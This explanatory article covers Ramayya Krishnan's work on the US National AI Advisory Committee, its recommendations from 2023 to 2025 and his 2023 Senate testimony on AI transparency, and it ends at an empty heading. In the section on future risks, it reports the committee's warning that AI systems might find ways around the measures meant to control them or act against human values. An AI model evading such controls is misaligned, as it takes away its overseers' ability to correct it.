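# Ramayya Krishnan and the US National AI Advisory Committee

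## Who Krishnan is and what the committee was set up to do

Ramayya Krishnan is a professor of management science and information systems at Carnegie Mellon University. In April 2022 the US Department of Commerce appointed him to the first National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the President on AI. Congress had required the panel in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a federal programme for AI research. NAIAC makes recommendations but cannot make rules or compel agencies to act.

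### Krishnan's career

Krishnan holds a doctorate in management science and information systems. Management science uses mathematical models and data to improve organisations' decisions. RAi UK's short biography, *Professor Krishnan Ramayya*, lists his research areas as e-commerce, information risk management and the responsible use of AI. He joined the Carnegie Mellon University faculty in 1988 and became dean of its Heinz College, which teaches information systems and public policy, in 2009 after a year as interim dean. In 2019 he was president of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research and analytics, according to the university's *CMU Dean Appointed to National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*.

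He was also the founding faculty director of the Block Center for Technology and Society, which the university opened in 2019 with a gift from the technology executive Keith Block and his wife, Suzanne Kelley. The centre studies how new technology affects work and society, and takes the results to policymakers. Krishnan did much of his policy work through the centre while he was dean.

He no longer holds either post. Kirsten Martin, a scholar of technology ethics, succeeded him as dean on 1 July 2025 and he returned to the faculty, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*. He stepped down as head of the Block Center the same month. The university's notice of that change gives his title as William W. and Ruth F. Cooper Professor of Management Science and Information Systems. Some older biographies online still list his former posts, including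 RegHorizon's *Ramayya Krishnan*, which has him as dean, and the RAi UK page, which has him as head of the Block Center.

When Krishnan joined NAIAC, he told the Pittsburgh radio station WESA, for its report *CMU dean to help launch new federal artificial intelligence initiative*, that transparency and responsible use would help more sectors of the economy adopt AI, which would give the country a competitive advantage. He also wanted people to be able to acquire the skills that AI-related jobs require.

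### What the Act requires

The section of the U.S. Code titled *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish the committee in consultation with the White House science office, the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The committee advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office responsible for the federal programme that the Act calls the Initiative.

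The Act lists thirteen subjects for advice. Seven concern the Initiative itself:

- the progress that agencies have made with it
- the use of its resources to improve government operations such as health care and disaster recovery
- the need to update it
- the balance of its activities and funding
- the value of its strategic plan for US leadership
- its management and coordination
- its treatment of ethical, legal, safety and security issues

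The other six, which go well beyond the programme, are US competitiveness, the state of the science ("including progress toward artificial general intelligence"), the workforce, cooperation with allies, accountability and legal rights, and opportunities for different regions of the country. The recommendations that the committee later adopted mostly address these wider topics rather than how officials run the Initiative.

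The chair must also set up a subcommittee on AI and law enforcement. Its subjects include bias (particularly in facial recognition), data security, how police and security agencies might adopt AI, and the legal standards that should apply.

Under the Act, the Secretary appoints members from universities, companies, non-profit and civil society groups and federal laboratories, and has to consider suggestions from Congress, industry, scientific bodies, and the defence and law enforcement communities. The Act doesn't set the size of the committee or the length of a term. Those come from the charter, which every federal advisory committee needs before it can operate. The *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that supports the committee, was signed in September 2021 and provided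 for at least nine unpaid members with three-year terms. A member could serve two terms in a row at the Secretary's discretion and then had to sit out a year. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) added a ceiling of 35 members and allowed shorter terms, so that membership could turn over in stages.

The Act also requires the committee to report to the President and to ten committees of Congress, five in each chamber. The first report was due within a year of 1 January 2021, and another is due at least every three years after that. The government had not appointed any members by the first deadline, and the committee's Year 1 report did not come out until May 2023.

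### The first 27 members

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2021) called for nominations in September 2021. On 14 April 2022 it announced 27 members, whom NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists with their employers. Twelve members came from companies and seven, including Krishnan, came from universities. The other eight came from non-profit groups, policy institutes, a trade association and the labour movement.

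Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI chaired the committee, and James Manyika of Google was vice chair. Members from industry included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, and people from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Amanda Ballantyne, the only member from organised labour, directed the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions. Janet Haven ran Data & Society, a research institute studying the social effects of technology. The academics included the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg of Cornell and the law professor Daniel Ho of Stanford.

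Many members came from firms that sell AI to the government, so conflicts of interest were a practical problem. Members appointed for their individual expertise are special government employees, so federal conflict-of-interest law applies to them, and NIST's 2024 charter requires them to file a confidential financial disclosure every year. Members can also recuse themselves from a vote.

Krishnan's first term ran from April 2022 to April 2025, according to NAIAC's web page, *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025). It is unclear whether he received a second. NIST's web page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated in July 2026, has no member list and directs readers to request one by email.

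### From working group to vote

Working groups do most of the drafting. In its first year the committee had five, on trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, competitiveness and international collaboration. It held three public meetings that year. According to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), it then rearranged the groups and began to hold public sessions almost every month. By April 2024 Krishnan was co-chairing the AI Futures group with Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot. Its other members were Clark, the philosopher David Danks, Ashley Llorens of Microsoft and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services. The group planned to work on AI for science, AI hardware, and how to measure AI's effects on society and the economy.

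To produce a text, a working group typically chooses a subject and invites outside experts to brief the committee in public. In February 2024, for example, AI Futures organised a panel on AI in science with speakers from Google, Microsoft, NASA, Caltech and Carnegie Mellon. The working group then writes a draft, which goes to a public meeting for debate. NAIAC's *Final Meeting Agenda* (2024), for 2 May, links to that day's drafts and sets aside two hours and 35 minutes for working group updates and deliberation on the drafts, and ten minutes for public comments.

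Under the charter, a subcommittee's advice has to go through the full committee, which must agree to it first. This applies even to the law-enforcement subcommittee, although the Act provides for it to advise the President. The committee can act only with a quorum, roughly half of the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter.

NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for 22 February show how such a vote works. Federal agencies keep public inventories of the ways they use AI, and at the time they could leave out "common commercial products". The law-enforcement subcommittee proposed narrowing that exception so that it no longer covered law enforcement tools that affect people's rights or safety. Some members asked why the draft did not replace the exception with a new requirement. The subcommittee answered that the inventory rules apply to every federal agency and it preferred to work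 within them. Vogel then called the vote. Seven members, including Krishnan, approved the text as it stood, and eleven approved it "with edits". Llorens recused himself and five members were absent.

The most common vote that day was "approve with edits", which means the committee adopts a text on condition that the drafters make the changes agreed in the discussion. The published version can therefore differ from the draft on the agenda. In the next proposal, members replaced "external review" with "oversight" to make clear that government officials would do the reviewing. Krishnan was absent for that vote and the one after it.

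The minutes are useful evidence of his position on a given text but much weaker evidence of authorship, since a member can vote for a text without having had the idea or written the draft.

### Recommendations, findings, statements and proceedings

The committee publishes several kinds of document, and they carry different weight. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive list from January of that year, puts 19 documents with recommendations in one group and 14 "non-decisional" documents in another. The main types are these:

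| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Asks the President or federal agencies to take a particular step | *AI's Procurement Challenge* (October 2023) |
| Finding | Sets out what the committee concluded about a subject, without a request for action | *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (October 2023) |
| Statement | Takes a position on a current event or debate | *On AI and Existential Risk* (October 2023) |
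| Proceedings | Records a public session with outside speakers | *AI and Just Transitions for American Workers* (October 2024) |

The committee may vote separately on the findings and recommendations in a single document. On 22 July 2024, it passed the recommendations in a paper on field tests of police AI tools, and NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2024) lists a vote on the paper's findings for 4 September.

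A text can also change type before publication. The agenda for 2 May 2024 listed two versions of a draft on minimum standards for data transparency, one under findings and recommendations and the other with findings only. A paper on the same subject appears in NIST's archive under proceedings. So a proposal for standards that the government might have applied to the AI models it buys seems to have become a record of a discussion.

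The labels are not fully reliable, though. NIST lists the Year 1 report as non-decisional, but the report contained many of the recommendations that the committee later claimed had produced results.

Members may also speak for themselves, but if they mention their seat on the committee, the charter requires a disclaimer that the views are their own. Four members published a joint view under such a disclaimer in the Year 1 report, titled *Member Perspective* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023). The same rule applied to Krishnan when he put his own proposals to the Senate in September 2023.

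### What "advisory" means in practice

Under its charter, NAIAC functions "solely as an advisory body". The Act does not require the President or any agency to accept its recommendations, or even to reply to them. The committee also has no staff or money of its own to carry them out. In 2024, NIST estimated that running the committee cost about $750,000 a year, plus the time of two full-time employees.

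The committee also depends on the executive branch for routine matters. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members and picks the chair. A NIST employee, the designated federal officer, calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda, and can end a meeting when that officer judges it to be in the public interest. In March 2025, a person familiar with the committee's first report to the Trump administration told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that after the vote the report would go first to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, and then to the White House (*AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations*, 2025).

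Under this arrangement, the committee provides detailed proposals that an administration can adopt if it chooses. An administration with other priorities can ignore them, and it can also leave the committee without meetings. NIST's page listed no upcoming meetings in July 2026, although the agency was still accepting nominations for new members.

### NIST and the AI Risk Management Framework

Besides giving the committee administrative support, NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* means setting the policies, roles and lines of responsibility that support the other three. *Map* means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. *Measure* means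 testing and tracking those risks, using numbers where possible and qualitative judgement elsewhere. *Manage* means deciding which risks to deal with first, acting on them, and planning for failures. A bank with a loan-scoring model, for instance, would name someone responsible for it (govern), identify the applicants it might treat unfairly (map), compare error rates across groups (measure), and then fix, restrict or withdraw the model (manage). NAIAC urged federal agencies to adopt the framework. Krishnan's later NIST-funded research at Carnegie Mellon is mostly about the measure function.

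## What the committee told the President, 2023 to 2025

NAIAC began with a long report to the White House in May 2023. It then switched to short papers on single subjects, several about AI safety and how to measure it. The Biden administration took steps that matched much of the 2023 report, but it is harder to show that the committee caused them.

### The Year 1 report

NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) contains 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions under four themes: trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, and international cooperation. It includes a note that it might not reflect every member's complete opinion.

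The first action was for the White House to encourage federal agencies to apply NIST's AI RMF, or an equivalent, at every stage of an AI system's life. As a start, the committee proposed an executive order directing at least three agencies to try the framework and report on its benefits and difficulties within a year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, or another central office would then judge whether to extend it across the government. To encourage private companies to use the framework, the committee suggested training, procurement policies and conditions on federal funding.

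The committee also wanted each major agency to have a senior official in charge of AI, such as a chief AI officer, who would promote the technology, manage its risks and oversee purchases. Its evidence that existing arrangements were failing came from research that Daniel Ho, a committee member, had co-written. An earlier executive order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for AI, but 36 of the 40 agencies examined had not done so. Of 23 large agencies known to have a significant use of AI in 2020, 13 had not published the inventory that a later order required.

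The committee also proposed an AI Research and Innovation Observatory, because the government lacked reliable data on its own AI spending and use. The observatory would standardise how agencies label AI projects, follow research in companies and universities, look for neglected areas, and publish its results at least every three years. The committee recommended that NIST get more money and work on "clear, specific, repeatable metrics" that cover a system's social effects as well as its technical performance. It argued that Congress had authorised more than $1 billion for AI work at several agencies in 2021 but had not provided all of it.

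### Four members wanted a stronger report

Amanda Ballantyne, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan and the law professor Frank Pasquale welcomed many of these proposals but thought they were too tactical. In their joint statement, they argued that the committee should have built its work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles published by the White House in October 2022. They called the report's mention of the Blueprint "insufficient".

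Their disagreement was partly about how far voluntary guidance and executive orders could go. They pointed to the money, data and computing power that AI companies had accumulated, and wanted Congress to pass laws, beginning with data privacy. They also asked for public-interest audits, ways for people to get redress for harms, and protection for workers when employers use algorithms to hire, monitor and fire them. Krishnan did not sign the statement or publish a perspective of his own in the report.

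The committee later moved some way towards them. In October 2023 it recommended that agencies combine the AI RMF with an explicit commitment to civil rights. According to NAIAC's summary in its Year-Two Insights Report, each agency should define algorithmic discrimination within its own jurisdiction and build the technical capacity to act against it. By April 2024 Haven was co-chairing the working group on safety, trust and rights.

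### A response team and a system for reporting harm

In *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (October 2023), NAIAC asked the government to set up an AI Lead Rapid Response Team (ALRT). The Department of Commerce would lead it, with support from agencies such as the Departments of Defense and Energy. The team would catalogue AI incidents, record vulnerabilities, test models, recommend fixes and coordinate the response to threats. It would cover commercial, government and military systems, so some of its work would be classified.

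The committee's examples of what the team might watch for were deepfake videos in circulation, systems that leak users' information, criminal uses of AI, and effects on the stability of financial markets. Volunteer incident databases, red-teaming events (in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses) and company pledges already covered some of this. The committee called these efforts "piecemeal" and wanted one institution to connect the companies that sell AI, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it.

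The committee modelled ALRT on cybersecurity's first computer emergency response team (CERT). The Pentagon's research agency had set up CERT inside the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre run by Carnegie Mellon. The committee wanted to place ALRT in an existing centre of this kind, which would save time and money and let companies share proprietary information in a trusted setting. It did not specify a budget. It also did not propose a legal duty to report incidents, so the team would have depended heavily on companies' cooperation.

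Krishnan had proposed the same idea to the Senate a month earlier, and his university ran the centre that the committee cited as a precedent. Both facts suggest a connection between him and the recommendation, but the committee did not say who wrote it.

In November 2023 the committee recommended a pilot system for reporting "adverse events", meaning harm that an AI system causes after its release. Developers, organisations that deploy AI and ordinary users would be able to file reports. In its summary, the committee said the system was needed because the government did not understand the emerging risks of advanced models well enough to regulate them. The proposal overlaps with ALRT's list of incidents, but ALRT would also have investigated incidents and responded to them.

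Later papers developed the case for reporting. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), points out that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform once in use. Policymakers therefore tend to learn of a problem only when it becomes a crisis, as happened with social media. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites the committee's 2023 work on one benefit of incident reports, which is that they help people discover new risks. Other benefits include preventing repeats of past harms, checking whether safeguards work, and helping insurers estimate risk.

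### What the AI Safety Institute needed

NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to develop tests and standards for AI. A month later, NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out what the institute would need to succeed.

The committee mainly asked for enough money to employ full-time researchers, buy computing power and award grants. NIST was also assembling a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups to help with the work. The committee valued this help but did not want sensitive or essential research to depend on volunteers alone. It wanted the institute, as part of a neutral agency, to set the research agenda and lead the critical parts.

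The committee did not name a sum, but it noted that Britain had announced an initial £100 million for its own institute and that comparable American research centres often had budgets above $100 million. It suggested that the institute, among other tasks, develop standards for red-teaming and for authenticating AI-generated content, create an auditing framework, advise on using the AI RMF in different organisations, and provide a "safe harbor" in which companies could share information about failures. It also brought back the observatory from the Year 1 report, this time as a group of outside experts who would work with the institute's staff.

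### Existential risk and present harm

In October 2023, the committee published two documents about longer-term dangers. One was a brief statement on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Its central point, which the committee later quoted, was that arguments about this risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI". The committee added that these arguments should not crowd out AI's benefits either.

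The other, NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), gave much more space to the longer-term risks. It came from the AI Futures working group and drew on an August 2023 hearing with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Francesca Rossi and Stuart Russell. The possible catastrophes included AI systems that act unpredictably, interference in elections, and the use of AI in cyberattacks or biological weapons. The group also mentioned superintelligent AI that acts against human values, and warned that AI systems might find ways around the measures meant to control them.

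The two documents differ in emphasis but are compatible, because the statement is about how to divide attention and the findings are about what might go wrong. The findings include experts' proposals to license some systems, set safety standards before high-risk products reach the market, and require "kill switches". The committee attributed these proposals to the experts and did not ask the President to adopt them. It also recorded disagreement over whether the risks were existential, how likely they were and when they might arrive. It described many of the catastrophes as extreme versions of familiar problems such as misuse.

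The working group ended the findings by calling for research on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) or "carefully conducted reliability and model validation studies", because the inner workings of large models are hard to explain. Krishnan also argued for model validation in his own name, but the findings do not credit him with this passage.

### A broad definition of AI safety

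The next spring, the committee returned to the division between present and future risks. It heard two panels of experts on 5 March 2024 and in May published *AI Safety*, which contains three findings and two recommendations.

The committee defined safety broadly enough to include both bias in today's simple decision systems and the possible use of advanced models to make weapons. It also argued that nobody can establish a system's safety by testing the model alone. A language model may work as designed and still help a criminal write convincing phishing emails, and people may trust a system too much to notice its mistakes. The committee drew a parallel with the Quebec Bridge collapse and Chernobyl, where organisational failings mattered as well as technical ones.

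The committee was critical of how the field measured AI systems. It cited a survey in which 86% of evaluations of generative AI assessed what the system could do, with little attention to how people interact with it or how it affects society. Drawing on work by Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon, one of its expert speakers, and her co-authors, the committee reported that red-teaming was comparatively established but had no agreed best practice and no standard for documenting results. It judged the evidence for catastrophic risks "largely speculative" at that time, but accepted that preparing for them was part of safety work.

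The committee therefore asked the Safety Institute to develop evaluation standards for the whole range of risks. It asked the federal government to fund research on measurement through NIST, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies. It wanted particular support for social and organisational testing because there was so little of it. In the meantime, it said, agencies could use existing methods such as impact assessments and trials in real conditions.

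The 86% figure supports funding the neglected kinds of test because it shows where evaluators put their effort. But it is not evidence that those tests would predict harm accurately, and the committee acknowledged that the science of measuring AI's effects was young.

### Data transparency and the remaining recommendations

In May 2024 the committee also published proceedings on data transparency, which NAIAC's *Archived Information* (2025) lists as *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models*. They followed a February panel with speakers from the health data company Komodo Health, the Data & Trust Alliance, the AI platform Hugging Face and the Department of Health and Human Services. Because they are proceedings, they contain no formal request to the President or an agency. Krishnan made specific proposals on data transparency in his own name.

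The committee also asked for a national AI literacy campaign, new training for adults who need a second chance at a career, and help for older workers, veterans and carers. It wanted agencies to buy AI more competently and to protect privacy when they use data to check for discrimination. Five papers from 2024 dealt with law enforcement. Their recommendations included fuller public inventories of AI tools, published rules for high-risk uses, and field tests. The committee also recommended that companies using widely available generative models voluntarily assess the risks, that the government do more to support AI in science, and that emerging economies have a place at international AI meetings.

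### Krishnan's documented part

In the first year, Krishnan belonged to the working groups on research and development and on international cooperation, but chaired neither. NAIAC's first report attributes its contents to the working groups and the full committee, so readers cannot tell which passages he wrote or influenced.

By April 2024 he had a more prominent role as co-chair of the AI Futures working group. In May the committee published two papers on AI for science, one of the group's subjects. His group probably contributed to them, but he is not credited with either in the working group list. His co-chairmanship is documented only from April 2024, so it is unclear whether he led the group six months earlier, when it produced the findings on future risks.

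The paper on AI safety is unusual in naming contributors: Haven, Ho, O'Sullivan, Paula Goldman of Salesforce, Ashley Llorens of Microsoft and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Krishnan is not among them and appears only in the list of all the committee's members.

### What the government did with the advice

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI, on 30 October 2023, five months after the Year 1 report. NAIAC's Year-Two Insights Report matched parts of the order with the committee's own recommendations under the heading "Adoptions to Date". Some of the matches are close, but a match does not show that the advice caused the action. The table covers the main proposals up to May 2024.

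| NAIAC's advice | What the government did | What connects the two |
|---|---|---|
| Test the AI RMF in at least three agencies and report within a year | The order called on several departments to adopt the framework | The aim matches; NAIAC did not list a pilot of the kind it proposed |
| Put a senior AI official in each major agency | The order required chief AI officers | A close match, soon after the report |
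| Create an Emerging Technology Council | The order created a White House AI Council | A partial match; earlier groups had proposed similar bodies |
| Build a national AI research resource | The order launched a pilot | The order credited an earlier task force |
| Set up ALRT | NAIAC listed no matching action | None shown |
| Pilot adverse event reporting | NAIAC listed no matching action | None shown |
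| Fund the Safety Institute and its own research | NIST had already launched the institute | The launch came before the advice |

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), for example, was meant to give universities and small organisations access to data and computing power. A separate federal task force published a plan for it in January 2023, and NAIAC contributed by endorsing that plan. The executive order described the pilot as "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force".

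The committee's claim about the Safety Institute is even weaker. The Year-Two report lists the December 2023 recommendation as "now" implemented by the White House and summarises it as a call to create such an institute. But the institute already existed when the committee made the recommendation, which was about funding, independence and tasks. Its existence is therefore not evidence that the government followed the advice.

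The case that the committee influenced the creation of chief AI officers is stronger, because the match is close and the timing fits, although some agencies already had officials in similar roles. There is also one sign of influence in Congress. NAIAC reported that the sponsors of the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that did not become law, had cited the committee's work as a foundation.

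Several of these measures changed after Donald Trump returned to office. He revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. That April, OMB replaced its Biden-era guidance on agencies' use of AI but kept the chief AI officers, a role the order had created.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to act as the main contact for companies that want their models tested. The government kept a centre for AI measurement at NIST, as the committee had wanted, but gave it a narrower focus than the committee had recommended in May 2024.

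### The report to the Trump administration and the committee's later status

The committee also drafted advice for the new President, *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump*, dated 22 January 2025 (NAIAC, 2025). The agenda for 28 January set aside 50 minutes to discuss the draft and vote (NAIAC, 2025).

The committee approved the draft at that meeting, according to MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump*. The draft proposed solutions for each of ten priority issues as a way to advance American leadership and competitiveness in AI. It is unclear whether the White House acted on the report or replied to it.

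The report is the last document the committee is known to have voted on. Krishnan's first term ended about three months later. NIST had no meetings scheduled in July 2026, and it is unknown whether the committee has met since then.

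## What Krishnan asked Congress to do in 2023

On 12 September 2023 Krishnan testified before the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on consumer protection, product safety and data security. In his written testimony, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he complained that the leading AI vendors would not disclose what data they had trained their models on, or how they had trained them to avoid harmful answers. Organisations were considering using these models in health care, recruitment and criminal justice. He asked Congress to make federal agencies use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, require labels on AI-generated content, require audited documents for high-stakes systems, and set up a team to respond to AI failures.

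Krishnan told the senators that he was speaking for himself, not for NAIAC. Victoria Espinel, who ran the software trade group BSA and also sat on NAIAC, gave a similar disclaimer. The other witnesses were Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on deepfakes, and Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies.

### Federal agencies and the AI RMF

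Krishnan wanted every federal agency to use the framework whenever it designed, developed, bought, used or managed AI. Four months earlier, NAIAC had advised starting with a trial in at least three agencies. He expected that a federal requirement would also encourage responsible use of AI outside government.

The idea had support from industry. Espinel's written testimony (2023) cited the precedent of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which federal agencies have had to use since 2017 but which is voluntary for everyone else. Strayer's written testimony (2023) encouraged the government to explore putting the AI RMF into federal contracts. Senator Jerry Moran said at the hearing that he had offered an amendment to the annual defence bill to require agencies to apply the AI RMF.

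The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, was more cautious. In *Testimony on "The Need for Transparency in AI" to the Senate Subcommittee*, its analyst Hodan Omaar supported the framework but said it was "not a silver bullet". She gave the example of two shopping sites, one that recommends products based only on a customer's tastes and another that also considers the customer's budget. Both could work without error and still treat richer and poorer customers differently, and no technical standard can settle which is fairer.

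This is an argument against relying on the framework alone, which Krishnan did not propose, but it shows one way the mandate could fail. The AI RMF includes steps for measuring risk but doesn't set how much is acceptable, so an agency could follow every step and still deploy a poor system. Krishnan proposed using "profiles", versions of the framework for particular uses. In his written replies to senators, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said that profiles could set acceptable risk thresholds. Someone would still have to write a profile for each use and justify its threshold.

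As of December 2026, Congress has not made the AI RMF compulsory for all agencies. OMB has issued the closest equivalent. Tech Policy Press' *A Big Week for AI Policy in the Biden Administration* describes a memorandum that directed agencies to strengthen their governance of AI and manage its risks. The guidance that replaced it in April 2025 still directs agencies to test high-impact systems before use. A later administration can rewrite these instructions without going to Congress.

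### Labels for AI-generated content

Krishnan asked Congress to require every model that produces content to label it, and to require a tool that detects the label. The rule would cover both closed models and open-source ones, which anyone can download and modify.

Krishnan had two techniques in mind for labelling AI-generated content, watermarks and provenance data. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content, such as small changes to an image's pixels that software can detect. Provenance data is a record attached to a file that shows how someone made and edited it. An industry coalition called C2PA was already developing a standard for these records. Labels would help people recognise deepfakes. They would also help AI developers, who need to know how much of the training data they collect from the web came from other models.

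The proposal was weakest for text. A text watermark has to work through the choice of words, so rewording a passage can destroy it. Krishnan acknowledged this problem in his written testimony. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked about deepfakes, he said that his proposal was for images and video and that text needed more research, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). But his written request covers all models that produce content, so as drafted it would have required chatbot makers to do something they had no reliable way to do.

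Gregory also saw problems with labels on video and images. Visible labels are easy to remove, and can disappear by accident when someone cuts a clip from a longer video. Many files also mix human and AI work, so viewers may learn little from a label that only reads "AI". He preferred records of how media was made, as long as they did not reveal who made it. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in a written statement that if nearly every product carried an AI notice, people would stop paying attention to the notices.

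Senator Ted Cruz asked in writing how often the best tools mistook authentic images for AI-generated ones. Krishnan replied with links to research papers but gave no error rate. In other written answers, he accepted that some open-source models would never comply, but said that voluntary adoption by all the major developers would still be "a major step forward". He also wanted an enforceable code of conduct for synthetic media, with an agency such as the Federal Election Commission to enforce it for elections.

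A label can show that a picture came from a compliant model, but an unlabeled picture may still be AI-generated, because a fraudster can use a model that doesn't add labels. The proposal is therefore more useful for tracing ordinary AI content than for stopping people determined to deceive.

No federal law imposes the general labelling duty that Krishnan wanted. Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy introduced the AI Labeling Act in 2023, which would have required visible labels and embedded data, but Congress did not pass it.

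### Audited data and a model validation report

Krishnan based his third request on what he called the AI pipeline: training data, models and applications. He took the idea from work he published with Kartik Hosanagar in 2023. An organisation that buys an AI system usually sees only the application, but a failure may come from the data or the model. He proposed two documents to deal with this.

The first covers the training data. Developers would record where the data came from, what rights they had to use it, and how they had checked it for bias. An independent auditor would verify the record. Developers would also have to respect website owners' instructions not to collect their data, and let people withdraw data already collected.

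The second is the model validation report. NIST would write standards for describing a system's purpose and measuring how reliable and useful it is. An auditor would test the system against those standards before anyone deployed it in a high-stakes setting. When asked which settings he meant, Krishnan named autonomous vehicles, health care, hiring and housing, and agreed that some national security uses should be included.

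Much of this came from *Toward AI Accountability*, a Carnegie Mellon University policy memo that Krishnan wrote with 13 co-authors and published in January 2023. Two passages on standards in his testimony repeat the memo almost word for word. The memo describes a "many hands" problem, in which data collectors, model builders, buyers and the people who install a system may each contribute to a bad result, so regulators should examine the whole system. It recommends mandatory audits above a set level of risk, with protection for trade secrets. It also proposes public compliance ratings and limits on liability, which Krishnan left out of his testimony.

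To see how the pipeline would work, suppose a company sells hospitals software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Stage | What happens | Document | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer collects past patient records from several hospitals | Data documentation: sources, rights and bias analysis | An independent auditor |
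| Model | The developer trains a model to predict sepsis | Statement of intended use and performance measures, under NIST standards | The auditor, during validation |
| Application | The hospital connects the model to its records and decides when an alert should sound | Model validation report | The auditor, who writes it before the tool goes into use |
| Use | Nurses act on the alerts | Monitoring results and incident reports | ALRT for incidents; Krishnan named no one for routine monitoring |

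At the application stage, the auditor might try the tool on the records of 1,000 past patients, 50 of whom developed sepsis. If it raises 140 alerts and 40 are correct, it has caught 80% of the cases, but 71% of its alerts are false. A well-staffed ward might accept that, but nurses on a busier ward might start to ignore the alerts, so the auditor has to test the tool as the hospital will use it. The auditor also has to compare its results for different groups of patients.

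Krishnan criticised vendors for hiding how they train and align their models, but neither document clearly requires them to disclose this. The first covers what went into the model and the second covers how the finished system performs.

### How far his three comparisons hold

Krishnan compared the data documentation to a nutrition label. The comparison suits plain facts, such as whether a developer had a licence for its medical records, better than it suits bias, which has no agreed unit like grams of sugar. Food labels also depend on shoppers reading them. Four months before the hearing, Meehan (2023) argued in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* that people often ignore disclosures or lack the knowledge to use them. A hospital's purchasing staff would probably get more from a data label than its patients would. Meehan wanted a funded agency, independent audits and real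 penalties. Krishnan's plan included the audits, but he proposed no penalties in his testimony.

He also compared the documentation to audited financial statements. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected this kind of comparison in a letter to the subcommittee. He wrote that the numbers in a ledger "either add up or don't", while no metric can establish the correct amount of privacy or safety. This oversimplifies accounting, because auditors also judge estimates, such as how many loans a bank's customers will fail to repay. But they follow detailed, shared rules, and AI auditors had nothing comparable in 2023. Strayer argued that regulation would not work without standards for measuring and evaluating models. Krishnan's plan partly reflects this point, because NIST would have to write the standards before an auditor could apply them.

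Krishnan compared the validation report to the work of Underwriters Laboratories, an organisation that tests electrical goods and other products for safety. A laboratory can test one kettle and learn a good deal about every other kettle of the same design, but the sepsis tool might perform differently in a hospital with older patients, or after a software update. Thierer pointed out that developers update some systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be out of date before they were finished. Krishnan asked for standards for continuous monitoring, which would help, but he did not say how large a change would require a new report.

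Industry's alternative, put forward by Espinel, was a law requiring companies to assess the impact of their own high-risk AI every year and certify publicly that they had done so. She argued that internal teams can consider information that would be hard to give outsiders without exposing trade secrets or private data. Self-assessment would be easier to start than Krishnan's scheme because it needs no new profession of AI auditors, but it leaves developers judging their own products. Cruz objected even to this proposal, comparing it to federal environmental reviews, which he said took four and a half years on average.

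Omaar raised a different concern, that greater transparency can make some systems less accurate. Her evidence was about explainable models, which give reasons for their results. Krishnan's two documents would not require a developer to replace an accurate model with a simpler one, so her objection mostly doesn't apply to them.

In his testimony, Krishnan did not name a regulator to enforce these proposals. When Senator Peter Welch asked about a single AI agency, Krishnan proposed giving existing agencies more money and expertise to govern AI in the fields they already oversee, and creating a new commission to coordinate standards with other countries.

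By December 2026 Congress had not passed a general requirement to produce either document. Some older laws cover particular products. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews certain medical AI tools before companies can sell them. In October 2026 Cantwell and Senator Mike Rounds were still urging the Trump administration to mandate federal AI safety standards and independent testing, as Johnson reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

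### A response team for AI failures

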